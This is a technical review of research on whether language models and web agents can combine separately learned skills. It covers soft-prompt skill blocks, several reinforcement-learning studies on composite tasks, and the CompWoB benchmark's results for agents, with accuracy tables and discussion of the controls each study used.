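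Each block was trained with operations that the model already knew, but the two blocks never appeared together in training. When Berthon and colleagues put both blocks in one prompt, the model did much better than when it had to learn the two operations from up to 100 prompt examples of each. They concluded that independently learned skills can combine without further training. They found a similar result in a small Skill-Mix test with two kinds of argument, modus ponens and statistical syllogism.

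The amount of combining in training mattered here too. A block trained on inverted parity alone averaged 36% when combined with known operations that were absent from its training. It scored 99% with the operation that leaves the digits unchanged and 95% with ordinary parity, but zero with adding or subtracting one. After training on combinations of up to three operations, the block's overall score was 85%.

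*When Skills Fail to Compose* re-examines the claim with six digit skills on four models and adds six record-editing skills on three models. For example, suppose a model must apply the shift and then inverted parity to 26647378. The shift gives 82664737, and inverted parity turns that into 11111000. A model that skipped the shift would answer 11110001. Depending on the model, 33–54% of answers for this pair of skills skipped the shift in this way, while none applied only the shift.

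Average accuracy in a single call was at most 6.4% on the digit pairs and 7.6% on record editing, while the two-call baseline described earlier reached at least 88.2%. That baseline shows that each block could do its own task and work on the other's output.

### Order, weak skills and layout

The two digit skills in the example give the same final answer in either order. Berthon and colleagues therefore counted the orders together, and theirs is the test that *When Skills Fail to Compose* repeated with each order scored separately. For three sets of learned blocks, the combined scores were within the range of the original results but hid a large difference:

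| Set of blocks | Both orders together | Shift first | Inverted parity first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.4% | 13.6% | 89.8% |
| 2 | 27.4% | 13.6% | 44.0% |
| 3 | 48.0% | 12.5% | 86.1% |

One order nearly always worked and the other nearly always failed, so a developer who saw only the first score could wrongly expect any such request to work about half the time. The original claim therefore holds largely for one order. The averages in the newer study's main tests are even lower, partly because those tests cover many more pairs and use only eight-digit inputs.

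Weak individual skills don't explain the failures. When the researchers kept only pairs whose skills had both passed a test on new string lengths, the product baseline was at least 99.9% on every model, but average single-call accuracy was still between 0.7% and 8.5%. The low two-call figure of 88.2% does reflect a weak skill, since one block on the largest model had failed to learn its task. The figure was 98.1% without the set containing that block.

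The models could do two operations in one call. When a learned block was combined with an operation that had appeared in its training, median accuracy was 100% in both orders on all four models. This comparison rules out a general limit on one-call answers, but it doesn't show whether the combination worked because the operation had appeared in the block's training or because it was part of the model's original training.

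The layout of the prompt was a more plausible explanation for the failure on pairs. The empty-gap test had already shown that most skills stopped working when they were further from their input, and a second block also adds distance. The researchers therefore retrained the skills with random blocks or neutral text inserted into half of the training prompts. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, every skill then still worked after 20 random rows (the lists of numbers that stand in for tokens). All the skills scored 100% alone, but the median accuracy on pairs was still 0.3%.

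A learned block might also do damage simply because its numbers are larger than those in the random blocks. To check, the researchers built random blocks with the same number of rows and the same magnitudes as the learned ones. On two of the four models, the first skill still worked with a matched random block but failed with a learned one in 25 and 23 of the 27 pairs. On the other two, this happened in only 9 and 12 pairs, mostly because the random block also disrupted the skill. Something other than length and magnitude must therefore cause the failure on the first two models, but the evidence is weaker for the others.

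Experiments on the models' internal activity did not identify a cause. The errors differed by task. In the digit task, answers showed only the second skill more often than only the first, though most matched neither skill alone. In record editing, the first edit appeared in 60–72% of answers and the second in 10–30%.

### Equally good blocks that are not interchangeable

If the problem is that the blocks were trained separately, training them together should help. The researchers retrained the block for each digit skill on two Qwen models, alongside frozen blocks for some of the other skills. They then tested each retrained block with those same frozen blocks, with newly learned blocks for the same operations, and with blocks for operations it had never been trained alongside.

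| Partner in the test | Median accuracy, 0.5B model | Median accuracy, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|
| The same block as in training | 98.0% | 95.3% |
| A new block for the same operation | 12.7% | 0.5% |
| A block for an operation left out of the joint training | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every new block scored at least 90% by itself, and the drop is far too large to come from small differences in solo accuracy. The original and new blocks were trained by the same method from the same starting values, and differed only in the examples they had learned from. The retrained skill had therefore adapted mainly to particular blocks rather than to the operations they performed. The researchers added the test with new blocks after seeing other results, and ran it on only two small models, so it needs repeating.

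This makes it harder to treat a skill as atomic, because two blocks can perform the same operation equally well on their own but behave quite differently in combination. A developer can't tell from solo scores which of them will work with the rest of the library.

Repairing a failed pair could also damage the skills in it. After the researchers adjusted one block using eight examples of the pair, that block's median solo accuracy fell to between 0.9% and 23.0%, depending on the model and the block's position. Including examples of the original skill kept solo accuracy at 89–99% but doubled the number of examples.

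Repairing the second skill to work with some first skills also did little to help it work with others. In a test on the smallest model, the researchers adjusted the second skill using 256 examples with each of several first skills. Average accuracy was 90.4% on those pairs but 10.4% with a first skill left out of the repair, compared with 5.7% before any repair.

This result differs from that of Zhao and colleagues, even though both experiments taught some combinations and tested others. One likely reason is that fine-tuning could change the whole model, including how it handles requests for several skills at once, while the repair could change only one small block. The experiments also used different tasks and models, so comparing them can't establish this explanation.

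### From learned blocks to ordinary agents

A tester who teaches skills by example can change one part of the training and hold the rest fixed. Atom-Task can show that three-step chains teach more than the same number of separate steps, and the partner test can show that the particular block matters even when the operation stays the same. Testers can rarely make such comparisons with a finished agent, because only its developer knows what it practised. They also have less control over skills that a model may already have learned in its original training, as with Skill-Mix.

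The failures of soft prompts may not carry over to ordinary agents, which usually get their skills from general training or written instructions. *When Skills Fail to Compose* also tested written instructions on a 7-billion-parameter model. The model read a short document for each record-editing skill, with a procedure and two worked examples, instead of using learned blocks. Average accuracy on pairs of skills in one call was 70.2% with the documents and 2.0% with the blocks. When the edits were to different parts of a record, accuracy was 91.7% with the documents and 1.2% with the blocks.

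The documents still interfered with each other on all six pairs of skills that changed the same total, where the order of the edits affects the answer. For example, adding 5 to 40 and then doubling gives 90, while doubling first gives 85. When the prompt contained documents for all six skills instead of just the two it needed, average accuracy fell to about 39%. Much of the documents' advantage came from the worked examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using text.

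Agents also work in many calls and see the page again after each action, which is closer to the two-call test than to the one-call test. But in the two-call test, the researchers chose the skill for each call and passed on the result. A web agent has to decide when one skill is finished and which comes next, so high two-call accuracy doesn't guarantee that an agent would complete the same sequence.

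The checks used on the blocks still apply to an agent's library of written skills or code. A developer who updates the password skill should rerun the combinations that include it, in each order users might request, even if the new version scores as well as the old one on its own.

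## Experiments that teach skills by reinforcement learning

The RL studies below reward a model mainly for a correct final answer, and most use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each problem, a program scores them, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. If every answer in the group is wrong, none is above average and the model learns almost nothing from that problem.

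This is a particular difficulty with composite tasks, because a model may fail nearly all of them at first. If it succeeds in 1% of attempts and writes eight answers per problem, it will have at least one correct answer to reinforce on only about 8% of problems. The result of RL can therefore depend on what the model practised beforehand as well as on the problems RL uses. Studies that seem to disagree often differ in one of these two factors.

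### RL on single skills only

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills and tested them on problems that need both. One pair consists of finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the roots of a polynomial. The test is to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, such as *x*⁵ + *x*³ − *x*² − 1 and *x*⁴ − 3*x*² − 4. These factorise into (*x*³ − 1)(*x*² + 1) and (*x*² − 4)(*x*² + 1), so the answer is *x*² + 1. Training used 1,000 problems, none of which combined the two skills.

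Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning often raised its scores on the single skills above 69%. On a task about rotated polygons, the score rose nearly 70 points from 13%. Scores on problems that combined the skills usually rose little, for example by 6 points, and scores on the polynomial problems did not improve. Qwen2.5-Math-7B showed the same pattern.

Not all of these failures are failures to combine skills. The model reached only 22% on one single skill, matching patterns of letters, so it was unlikely to do well on problems that also needed another. Even if it succeeds 69% of the time on each of two skills, the product baseline is only 48%. Sun, Hu and colleagues also chose test problems that a solver can't finish by applying one skill and then the other. A model that has practised finding divisors of whole numbers may fail because it hasn't learned that polynomials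 have common divisors too. The password and checkbox tasks, by contrast, stay the same when a tester puts them on one page.

Practice on the individual skills helped in some settings, and scores on combined problems rose by 7.5 and 15 points in the two settings with the largest gains. The gains shrank substantially when the researchers replaced one of the trained skills with a related one, and replacing both often removed or reversed them. The gains therefore depended on practising the right skills, and not just on doing more mathematics. Sun, Hu and colleagues suggest that RL can help a model combine skills if they are closely related and it has learned them well.

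RL was better at extending a single skill to harder problems. Training on easy logic puzzles, for instance, raised the model's accuracy on harder ones by 53 points.

### The same number of steps on single skills or on combinations

He and colleagues ran a more direct comparison with data structures, training one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations and another on sequences of 5 to 10 operations. A single operation might insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A sequence might continue by deleting the item at position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. The tests used sequences of up to 30 operations.

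Training on single operations helped only slightly with long runs of insertions. It gave little or no benefit on sequences that mixed insertions with deletions, however often the model had to switch between them. Two models from other families, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, showed the same pattern on mixed sequences. On segment trees, where the model has to merge results from separate branches, accuracy quickly fell to almost zero as the problems grew.

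Training on sequences produced much better scores on all three kinds of composite task, although accuracy on segment trees still fell sharply as size increased. This model also did about as well on single operations as the model trained only on those.

The two copies trained for the same number of steps, but the one trained on sequences practiced more operations. Each trained on 30 batches of 128 problems, or 3,840 in all. If the sequence lengths were evenly spread between 5 and 10 operations, the sequences contained about 28,800 operations, 7.5 times as many as the single-operation problems.

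The extra practice made no obvious difference to scores on single operations. But a difference too small to notice there could have a large effect on long sequences. Raising a model's accuracy on each operation from 99% to 99.9%, for example, would raise the share of 30-operation sequences it completes from 74% to 97%.

The segment-tree results are better evidence that practice at combining skills matters in itself, because both copies did almost perfectly on the separate parts of the task but only one could combine them reasonably well. Atom-Task, which gave models equal numbers of operations to practise under supervised fine-tuning, also found an advantage for practising whole chains. A run on single operations with 7.5 times as many steps would show how much of the difference in He and colleagues' experiment came from the amount of practice.

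Practice on sequences also had limits. The model did well when tested on search trees of a different shape, but improved only modestly on tasks that required a skill absent from training. One such task was to organise points by two coordinates instead of numbers by size.

### A pilot test with tool calls

He and colleagues also ran their comparison on tool calls, in which a model writes a command that makes software run a function, such as a weather lookup. They used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that checks whether a model writes the right calls for a request. They used two training sets of 300 requests each, one with requests that needed a single call and one with requests that needed several. In the second set, half the requests used the same function repeatedly and half required the model to choose among functions. The test had 100 requests with one call and 200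 with several.

Training on single calls again transferred poorly to requests that needed several, while training on several calls worked well for both kinds of request. As with the data structures, the multi-call training set gave more practice, with at least 600 calls compared with 300.

The calls in this test run in parallel, so they need not depend on one another. For example, a request for the weather in Paris and Rome needs two calls, and neither uses the other's result. The model writes both calls in one response, and the checker ignores their order if it doesn't matter. The pilot therefore doesn't test whether a model can use the result of one skill in the next.

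The poor transfer could have a simpler cause. The model may have learned to stop after the first call, because every fully correct response during single-call training contained exactly one. This would still be a serious fault in an agent, but a few training examples of requests that need two calls might be enough to fix it.

He et al. recommend that RL for practical use prioritize multi-step tasks whose results a program can check. Developers don't have to write all such tasks by hand, since *Composition-RL* (2026) builds harder training problems by joining existing ones that have checkable answers.

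### Single skills first, then RL on combinations

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separated learning the skills from learning to combine them. Each skill is a function that changes a string of letters, and a model has the skill if it can work out the function's output from its input. For example, if *f* reverses a string and *g* repeats the first letter of a string, then *f* turns "abc" into "cba", and *g*(*f*("abc")) is "ccba".

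The experiment had three stages:

1. The model learned the individual functions before RL. The data for this stage are for rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model on those of its own answers that turned out to be right.
2. RL then gave it problems that put one function inside another and rewarded correct final strings.
3. The test used pairs of functions that had not appeared together in training, and then problems with more than two functions.

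The datasets released with *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* include 500,000 RL problems with single functions, another 500,000 with pairs of functions, and a test set of problems with eight nested functions.

After RL on pairs of functions, the model could solve pairs it had not seen in training. It also improved on problems with more than two functions, although it had never trained on any. Yuan and colleagues conclude that RL can teach a new skill by combining old ones, rather than only making existing habits more frequent. The result on unseen pairs is more direct evidence, because the longer problems also require length generalisation.

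The ability also transferred to a different task, for which the model had learned the single skills but had never done RL on their combinations. The second task was therefore an atoms-only split, and the model's practice at combining came from the first task. We would expect such transfer if the model had learned a "meta-skill" like the one Zhao and colleagues proposed for writing. If it also occurs in agents, developers could teach an agent to combine skills on tasks that are easy to check and expect some benefit on others.

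*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used questions about invented people. One skill was recalling facts learned during training, and the other was finding facts in a passage supplied with the question. Composite questions required both. For example, one question could ask for the occupation of the business partner of a newspaper's new chief editor. The model might find the editor's name in the passage, then recall who the editor's business partner is and what that partner does.

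The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B either on the two skills separately or on composite questions. The table gives each fine-tuned model's accuracy on composite questions before any RL. A relation is a link such as "business partner" or "occupation".

| Fine-tuning data | Sequence of relations seen in training | New sequence of known relations | Sequence with a new relation |
|---|---|---|---|
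| The two skills separately | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
| Composite questions | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |

RL on 12,800 composite questions then nearly doubled the first model's scores in all three columns. Models that had learned only one of the two skills improved much less. Models fine-tuned on a tenth or a fifth of the composite questions gained almost nothing from RL, although they had started it with scores similar to those of the model that had learned both skills.

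Doubling 28% gives 56% on new sequences, below the 76% from fine-tuning on all 180,919 composite questions. Learning the single skills first mainly improved results on questions with new relations and reduced the number of composite questions needed. Averaged over the three kinds of question, RL on fewer than a tenth of the composite questions matched fine-tuning on the full set.

Cheng and colleagues then let the models try each question up to 512 times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. Even with 512 attempts, the model that had learned the single skills did clearly worse without RL than with it. For the model fine-tuned on composite questions, this gap had almost disappeared by 32 attempts. They take this as evidence that RL gave the first model a new ability but only made the second more consistent. Before RL, the first model usually went wrong early, while using the passage.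 Afterwards, 70% of its remaining first errors were in recalling facts, and they came much later in the sequence.

However, each question for a skill that Cheng and colleagues call atomic already required the model to follow a chain of two to five relations, either all from memory or all from the passage. The model had therefore practised chaining facts before RL and had to learn to do it across the two sources, which is a smaller step than learning to chain for the first time.

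### Withholding and restoring skills

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* tests its theory of skills and routing on the string functions from Yuan and colleagues. Kong, Liu and colleagues used 24 functions and added ten ways of routing results between them. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model on combinations of two and three functions and then trained it with RL. In a second version, they left four of the functions out of fine-tuning but still used all of them in RL.

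| Training | Pairs seen in training | New pairs | Triples seen in training | New triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with all functions | 91% | 30% | 83% | 22% |
| The same, then RL | 99% | 67% | 98% | 55% |
| Fine-tuning without four functions | 90% | 24% | 84% | 15% |
| The same, then RL | 99% | 52% | 96% | 36% |

These scores compare familiar and new combinations of the same size, so task length can't explain the difference. RL more than doubled accuracy on new pairs and triples, but the best model still got only 55% of new triples right, compared with 98% of familiar ones. Leaving functions out of the earlier fine-tuning lowered scores on new combinations even after the model had practised those functions during RL.

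Another experiment started from a model fine-tuned on chains of three functions and ran 300 steps of RL on either single functions or chains of three. On new chains of four, the fine-tuned model scored 4.8%. RL on single functions raised this to 14.8%, and RL on chains raised it to 42.6%. If success on each function were independent, these scores would correspond to success rates of about 47%, 62% and 81% per function. As in the experiment by He and colleagues, the model trained on chains got more practice in the same number of steps, because each chain used three functions.

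Kong and colleagues also removed eight of the 24 functions from RL, along with every combination that used them. The model did worse on tasks that needed those functions, even though the earlier fine-tuning had covered them. Adding the functions back to RL as single tasks didn't help much with deeper combinations, but adding them back inside combinations restored much of the lost performance.

Routing, the way results are passed between functions, followed a similar pattern. Performance fell when the researchers left one kind of routing out of training, and practice on shorter combinations that used it recovered most of the loss. Shorter combinations worked better than longer ones, perhaps because they made the missing kind of routing easier to pick out.

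Models did best on unseen combinations when RL used combinations that were absent from fine-tuning, and worst when fine-tuning had already covered all the combinations used in RL. Scores on familiar combinations hardly differed. A developer with a limited supply of composite tasks might therefore do better to divide them between fine-tuning and RL than to use the same ones in both.

### Whether fine-tuning must include combinations

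In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) got a result that seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct a form of arithmetic with only eleven numbers, in which counting returns to 0 after 10 and arbitrary symbols replace the digits. Some problems give a number and a list of operations to apply. Others give the result and ask for the starting number.

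A composite problem joins several simpler problems, and each answer becomes part of the next problem. For example, an unknown number times 5 is 5, so the number is 1. Adding that 1 to a second unknown number gives 1, so the second number is 0.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of the model on ordinary problems, but only one also saw composite problems with two parts. They then used RL to train both on composite problems with three to five parts. The version that had seen two-part problems improved substantially, while the other didn't improve at all. They conclude that, in their setting, RL can strengthen the ability to combine skills but can't create it. They also note the tension with Yuan and colleagues' work.

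The base model is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Cheng and colleagues saw large gains from RL with a model of the same family and size, and a similar pattern with models of 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. They had already trained their model on chains of facts, though, so a small model may still need some such training before RL.

Earlier exposure is harder to rule out. Any general language model has probably seen computer code that applies one function to the output of another, so the model that Yuan and colleagues trained may have already known what their notation meant. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* avoids this uncertainty by using a network whose original training data are fully known. The network first learned to rewrite strings of symbols. After RL, it solved held-out problems that it had rarely solved before RL, even when given many more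 attempts. But its original training already included chains of basic rewrites, so this result doesn't show that RL can teach chaining from nothing either.

The tasks also differ in how explicit their instructions are. An expression like *g*(*f*(*x*)) shows the order of the operations and where each result goes. In the arithmetic problems, the model must solve each part with a suitable method, store the answer under a new name and substitute it into the next part.

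The size of the first step seems to me the likeliest explanation.

Yuan and colleagues used RL on pairs of functions, whereas the arithmetic model went straight from single problems to problems with at least three parts. If it solved only one in a thousand of these at the start, groups of eight answers would contain a correct one for fewer than 1% of problems, and RL would have almost no correct answers to reinforce. By contrast, the model that Cheng and colleagues trained on separate skills could already answer 24–35% of composite questions.

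Researchers could test this explanation by taking the version that saw no composite problems, running RL on two-part problems first, and moving to longer ones only after it succeeds. If it learned, the original failure would have come from starting with problems that were too hard. If it still failed to learn despite getting some two-part problems right, examples of combining skills during fine-tuning would look more necessary.

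The table shows what each study's model had practised. The second column leaves out the model's original training, which may also have included combinations of skills.

| Study | Practice at combining before RL | RL problems | Effect on composite tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, Hu and colleagues | None | Single skills | Usually little or none |
| He and colleagues | None | Single operations | Little or none |
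| He and colleagues | None | Sequences of 5–10 operations | Large gains |
| Yuan and colleagues | None | Pairs of functions | Gains on new pairs and deeper combinations |
| Cheng and colleagues | Chains within each skill | Chains across both skills | Scores nearly doubled |
| Kong and colleagues | Chains of three functions | Chains of three functions | From 4.8% to 42.6% on new chains of four |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | None | Problems with 3–5 parts | No gain |
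| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Two-part problems | Problems with 3–5 parts | Large gains |

RL on single skills did little to improve performance on combinations in the first two rows, and RL on combinations helped in every other row except one. In that row, the model had been fine-tuned on separate problems and had to start with combinations of at least three parts, with no earlier practice at joining them. The only other case like this is the sequences of He and colleagues, which used simple operations that the model could probably already carry out in order.

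### Longer tasks and new combinations

Many of these tests make tasks longer and combine skills in new ways at the same time. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, separated these two changes using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player must use each of the given numbers once to reach a target. For example, 4, 3, 2 and 2 can make 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4.

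The researchers replaced the numbers in each solution with letters to get a pattern such as A × B × C + D, and treated equivalent expressions as the same pattern. They could then test longer puzzles or new patterns of the same length. They also made the patterns about equally common in training, because the usual way of generating puzzles produces far more additions than divisions.

One experiment on length generalisation trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on puzzles with three and four numbers and tested them on puzzles with up to six. A puzzle counted as solved if at least one of 32 attempts was right.

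| Numbers in the puzzle | In training? | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | Yes | 94% | 95% | 98% |
| 5 | No | 68% | 68% | 75% |
| 6 | No | 41% | 45% | 45% |

The models could solve many longer puzzles, but the scoring is generous. If all five-number puzzles were equally hard, the smallest model could score 68% by succeeding in only about 3.5% of attempts.

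To test new combinations without increasing their length, Park and colleagues removed the pattern A / B + C, and all the four-number patterns that extend it, from the training puzzles. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned to use them, first the three-number pattern and later the four-number ones. Before RL, the model could write such expressions but very rarely used them for the right puzzles, even with 512 times as many attempts as in training. RL therefore taught it when to use the patterns, though its original training surely included such simple arithmetic.

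Puzzles of the same length also varied in difficulty. Reaching 24 with (8 − 2) × (3 + 1) splits the work into two equal parts, while 8 / (3 − 8 / 3) requires the model to write the first division before it has worked out the three-number expression that follows. The smallest model was right 88% of the time when it divided one pair of numbers by another, 77% when it divided a three-number expression by a single number, and 61% when it divided a single number by a three-number expression. For the largest model, the figures were 91%, 83% and 80%.

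These figures cover only the answers in which a model chose the pattern, so they leave out puzzles where it should have used the pattern but didn't. They still show that one composite task can be considerably harder than another with the same number of steps. Matching the number of steps in an agent test therefore doesn't ensure equal difficulty if one task lets the agent finish each part in turn and the other makes it commit to a plan early.

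Park and colleagues criticise earlier RL studies, including the one by Yuan and colleagues, for measuring composition mainly by the number of functions in a chain. The criticism applies to the deeper tests in Yuan and colleagues' study, but not to its unseen pairs or to the new pairs and triples that Kong and colleagues tested.

### Supervised fine-tuning compared with RL

Several of the studies trained models on the same problems with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL). Yuan and colleagues found that supervised training on the same data did not produce the gains on deeper combinations or the transfer to another task that RL did. Cheng and colleagues started with the model that had learned the two skills separately and trained it with each method on the same 12,800 composite questions. Further fine-tuning gave the best scores on familiar sequences, but RL gave scores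 more than twice as high as fine-tuning on questions with new relations.

He et al. compared RL with fine-tuning on step-by-step solutions to sequences of insertions and deletions. Fine-tuning worked well on sequences of the lengths used in training but much worse on longer ones, where RL did better. A program generated all the solutions from the same hand-written templates, so the fine-tuned model saw very little variety. More varied solutions might have narrowed the difference.

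These comparisons match the amount of data but not the amount of computation. In RL, the model writes several answers to each problem and learns from them, including the wrong ones. Rejection fine-tuning is a closer comparison because it also uses the model's own answers, though only the correct ones. In the symbol-rewriting experiment, *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports that rejection fine-tuning helped at first and then levelled off, while RL went on to solve problems that the original network rarely could. RL's advantage is therefore less likely to come only from training on self-written answers.

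RL still depends on the skills a model learned in fine-tuning. In another experiment, Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned models to solve the arithmetic problems by working forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or by either method at random. They then trained the models with RL on longer problems. The model that knew both methods learned to choose the suitable one, and its accuracy rose from 47.0% to 95.7%. The accuracy of the model that knew only the forward method rose from 57.0% to 58.3%, and stayed at about 11% on problems that suited the backward method.

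Fine-tuning can also teach models to combine skills in new ways, not just to memorise. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues and in Atom-Task, models improved on new or longer combinations after imitating other combinations. The results of fine-tuning seem to depend heavily on whether the examples include combinations and how much those combinations vary.

RL isn't better in every respect, however. In a controlled comparison, Park and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning didn't produce the particular difficulty with expressions like 8 / (3 − 8 / 3) seen under RL. A worked example gives the model the correct first step, while in RL the model has to find that step itself before it can be rewarded for it.

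## Tests of agents on web pages, in software and in robots

The models in the RL experiments worked on strings, equations and lists. An agent on a web page must also handle a page that changes after every action and contains things the current skill doesn't need. CompWoB, the source of the checkbox, password and dialog example, is the clearest test of agents on named pairs and triples of skills. Furuta and colleagues ran it on models available in 2023, so its averages are out of date. But they also published a score for every task, and those scores help explain where the agents failed.

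### How CompWoB joins its tasks

Furuta and colleagues ranked 65 MiniWoB tasks by how often earlier web agents had completed them. They called a task easy if the average success rate was at least 80%, and medium if it was between 60% and 80%. They then drew tasks at random, discarded combinations that wouldn't work or wouldn't occur on a real website, and kept 50:

- 20 two-way combinations of easy tasks
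- 10 three-way combinations of easy tasks
- 5 combinations of four to eight easy tasks
- 5 combinations that lead from one page to another, such as from a login form to an email program
- 10 pairs of an easy task and a medium one

All the parts of a task share one page, except in the tasks with page changes. The researchers placed the HTML of each part at the same level and joined the instructions with phrases such as "and then". In one task, for example, the agent must click button ONE, then button TWO, and then select three named checkboxes and click Submit. Names and page elements vary between episodes, so an agent can't memorise the right clicks. Each task had 100 episodes, with the all-or-nothing scoring described earlier.

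### What the agents had learned

Three fine-tuned agents, WebGUM, HTML-T5 and HTML-T5++, were tested on combinations of MiniWoB tasks. Each had about 3 billion parameters and had been trained on recorded episodes of single tasks (282,000 episodes for HTML-T5++), but never on combinations.

Three other agents used GPT-3.5, a general model from OpenAI, with instructions and examples in the prompt. In RCI, the model drafts a plan, criticises and revises it, and then carries it out step by step. In AdaPlanner, the model writes the plan as a short program and rewrites the remaining steps if one fails. In Synapse, the model first simplifies the page and the instruction, using prompts designed for each MiniWoB task.

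The prompts for these agents did not always include examples of every task in a combination. Synapse's prompt contained examples of only one task. RCI's contained examples of only the first two, so it had no example of the third task in a three-task combination. GPT-3.5 may have been able to do the third task without one, but some failures could be due to the missing example rather than to the combination.

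Examples of the separate skills helped RCI on two-way tasks. It succeeded in 32.0% of attempts with no examples, 37.5% with examples of the first skill, 41.9% with examples of the second, and 46.9% with both. In the word-task experiments described earlier, more examples of the simple tasks usually lowered accuracy, but most of those prompts also contained examples of the combined task, which the simple examples could crowd out.

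### Scores by kind of task

The prompted agents averaged 94.0% on MiniWoB and 24.9% on CompWoB, while the fine-tuned agents averaged 85.4% and 54.8%. The differences between these averages don't accurately measure composition gaps, because the two benchmarks don't cover the same skills. The MiniWoB averages include hard tasks, such as picking a date from a calendar, which HTML-T5 completed only 16% of the time. Forty of the 50 composite tasks contain only easy parts, and HTML-T5 scored 99% or 100% on each of those parts alone. Comparing its score on these 40 tasks with its MiniWoB average of 85.6% therefore understates its composition gap.

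The table gives the scores of the best fine-tuned agent and of RCI, which was the best prompted agent overall.

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | HTML-T5++ | RCI with GPT-3.5 | RCI with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way | 20 | 73.9% | 46.9% | 71.5% |
| Three-way | 10 | 53.1% | 29.7% | 57.0% |
| Four to eight parts | 5 | 41.0% | 22.2% | 58.4% |
| With page changes | 5 | 69.8% | 0.0% | 11.6% |
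| One easy and one medium part | 10 | 51.1% | 8.8% | 45.0% |
| All tasks | 50 | 61.5% | 28.7% | 56.0% |

HTML-T5++ scored 100% on each easy part on its own, so its product baseline is 100% in the first four rows. Weak single skills therefore can't explain why it lost 26 points on pairs and 47 on triples.

The agent's score on triples is close to what a fixed risk of failure at each handover would produce. If every handover succeeded 73.9% of the time, the rate implied by the pairs, triples would score 0.739² = 54.6%, and the agent scored 53.1%. But the match could easily be a coincidence. There are only ten triples, with scores from 0% to 100%, so the standard error of their average is at least 12 points. The same calculation gives about 24% for the five longest combinations, but the agent scored 41.0% on them.

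Success depended more on which skills a task contained than on how many. HTML-T5++ succeeded 81% of the time on a four-part task made up of a link, a button, checkboxes and a dialog box, better than its average on two-part tasks. It completed one seven-part task in 32% of attempts, and adding a login form to that task reduced its success rate to zero.

HTML-T5++ failed every attempt at the task combining checkboxes, a password and a dialog box, although it had scored 100% on each of the three skills alone. RCI with GPT-4 succeeded in 28% of attempts. On another task, HTML-T5++ had to close a dialog box, click two buttons in order and enter a password, and it scored 100%. When ticking checkboxes replaced closing the dialog box, it scored 1%. Multiplying the success rates on the separate skills gives the same baseline for both of these tasks. The scores alone don't explain the difference, so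 a tester would have to watch the failed episodes to find the cause.

Furuta and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned models may generally combine skills better than prompted ones. They support this with a text task in which a model joins the last letters of a list of words. A fine-tuned model with 11 billion parameters scored 83% on lists of nine words and 5% on lists of twelve, while a prompted model almost fifty times as large scored 8% and 1% on the same lists. But the fine-tuned model had practised combining on 2,000 lists of each length from two to eight words, while the prompted model saw only four examples. The comparison therefore gives little support for the claim about agents trained only on single tasks.

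The CompWoB scores give mixed support too. With GPT-4, RCI did about as well as HTML-T5++ on pairs and triples and better on the longest combinations. It did far worse on tasks with page changes, perhaps because it plans before seeing the second page. The fine-tuned agents' lead in average score therefore depended partly on which general model the prompted agents used.

### Examples of the combined task

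To check that the tasks were feasible, Furuta and colleagues gave RCI two worked examples of each two-way combination. Its score rose from 46.9% to 56.8% with GPT-3.5 and from 71.5% to 82.9% with GPT-4.

This is a useful control because the combinations were no longer new to the agent. GPT-3.5 still failed 43% of attempts, so novelty probably doesn't explain all of its original failures. Two examples may be too few to teach a combination properly, but a longer instruction and a fuller page would make a task harder even if the agent knew the combination.

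The recorded mistakes also changed with the model. GPT-3.5 agents often skipped necessary steps, such as clicking on a text box before typing the password. GPT-4 agents seemed to do this less, but they made small errors that were enough to fail the whole task. In one episode, the agent looked for a button labelled "Submit" when the label was "submit", an error that has little to do with combining skills.

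### Instructions that mention the last part first

For every instruction, Furuta and colleagues wrote a second version that describes the same task but mentions its parts in a different order. For example, an instruction to click "previous" and then select a checkbox becomes an instruction to select the checkbox after clicking "previous". The agents had trained on, or seen examples of, instructions that list the steps in the order they are performed.

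The fine-tuned agents' average fell from 54.8% to 31.0%, and the prompted agents' average fell from 24.9% to 18.0%. The prompted agents lost fewer points partly because they started with a lower average, but they also lost a smaller share of their original score, 28% compared with 43% for the fine-tuned agents. RCI with GPT-4 fell from 56.0% to 43.5%, a relative drop of 22%.

One pair of skills shows that the wording itself can cause the failure. CompWoB includes clicking a button and clicking a link in both orders:

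| Order of the work | HTML-T5++, usual wording | HTML-T5++, reversed wording | RCI with GPT-4, usual wording | RCI with GPT-4, reversed wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button, then link | 86% | 4% | 92% | 56% |
| Link, then button | 97% | 58% | 98% | 92% |

HTML-T5++ could click a button and a link in either order when the instruction mentioned them in the order they had to be clicked. When told to click the link after clicking the button, it almost always failed, possibly because it started with whatever the instruction mentioned first. This can't be the whole explanation, since it succeeded in 58% of attempts when told to click the button after clicking the link.

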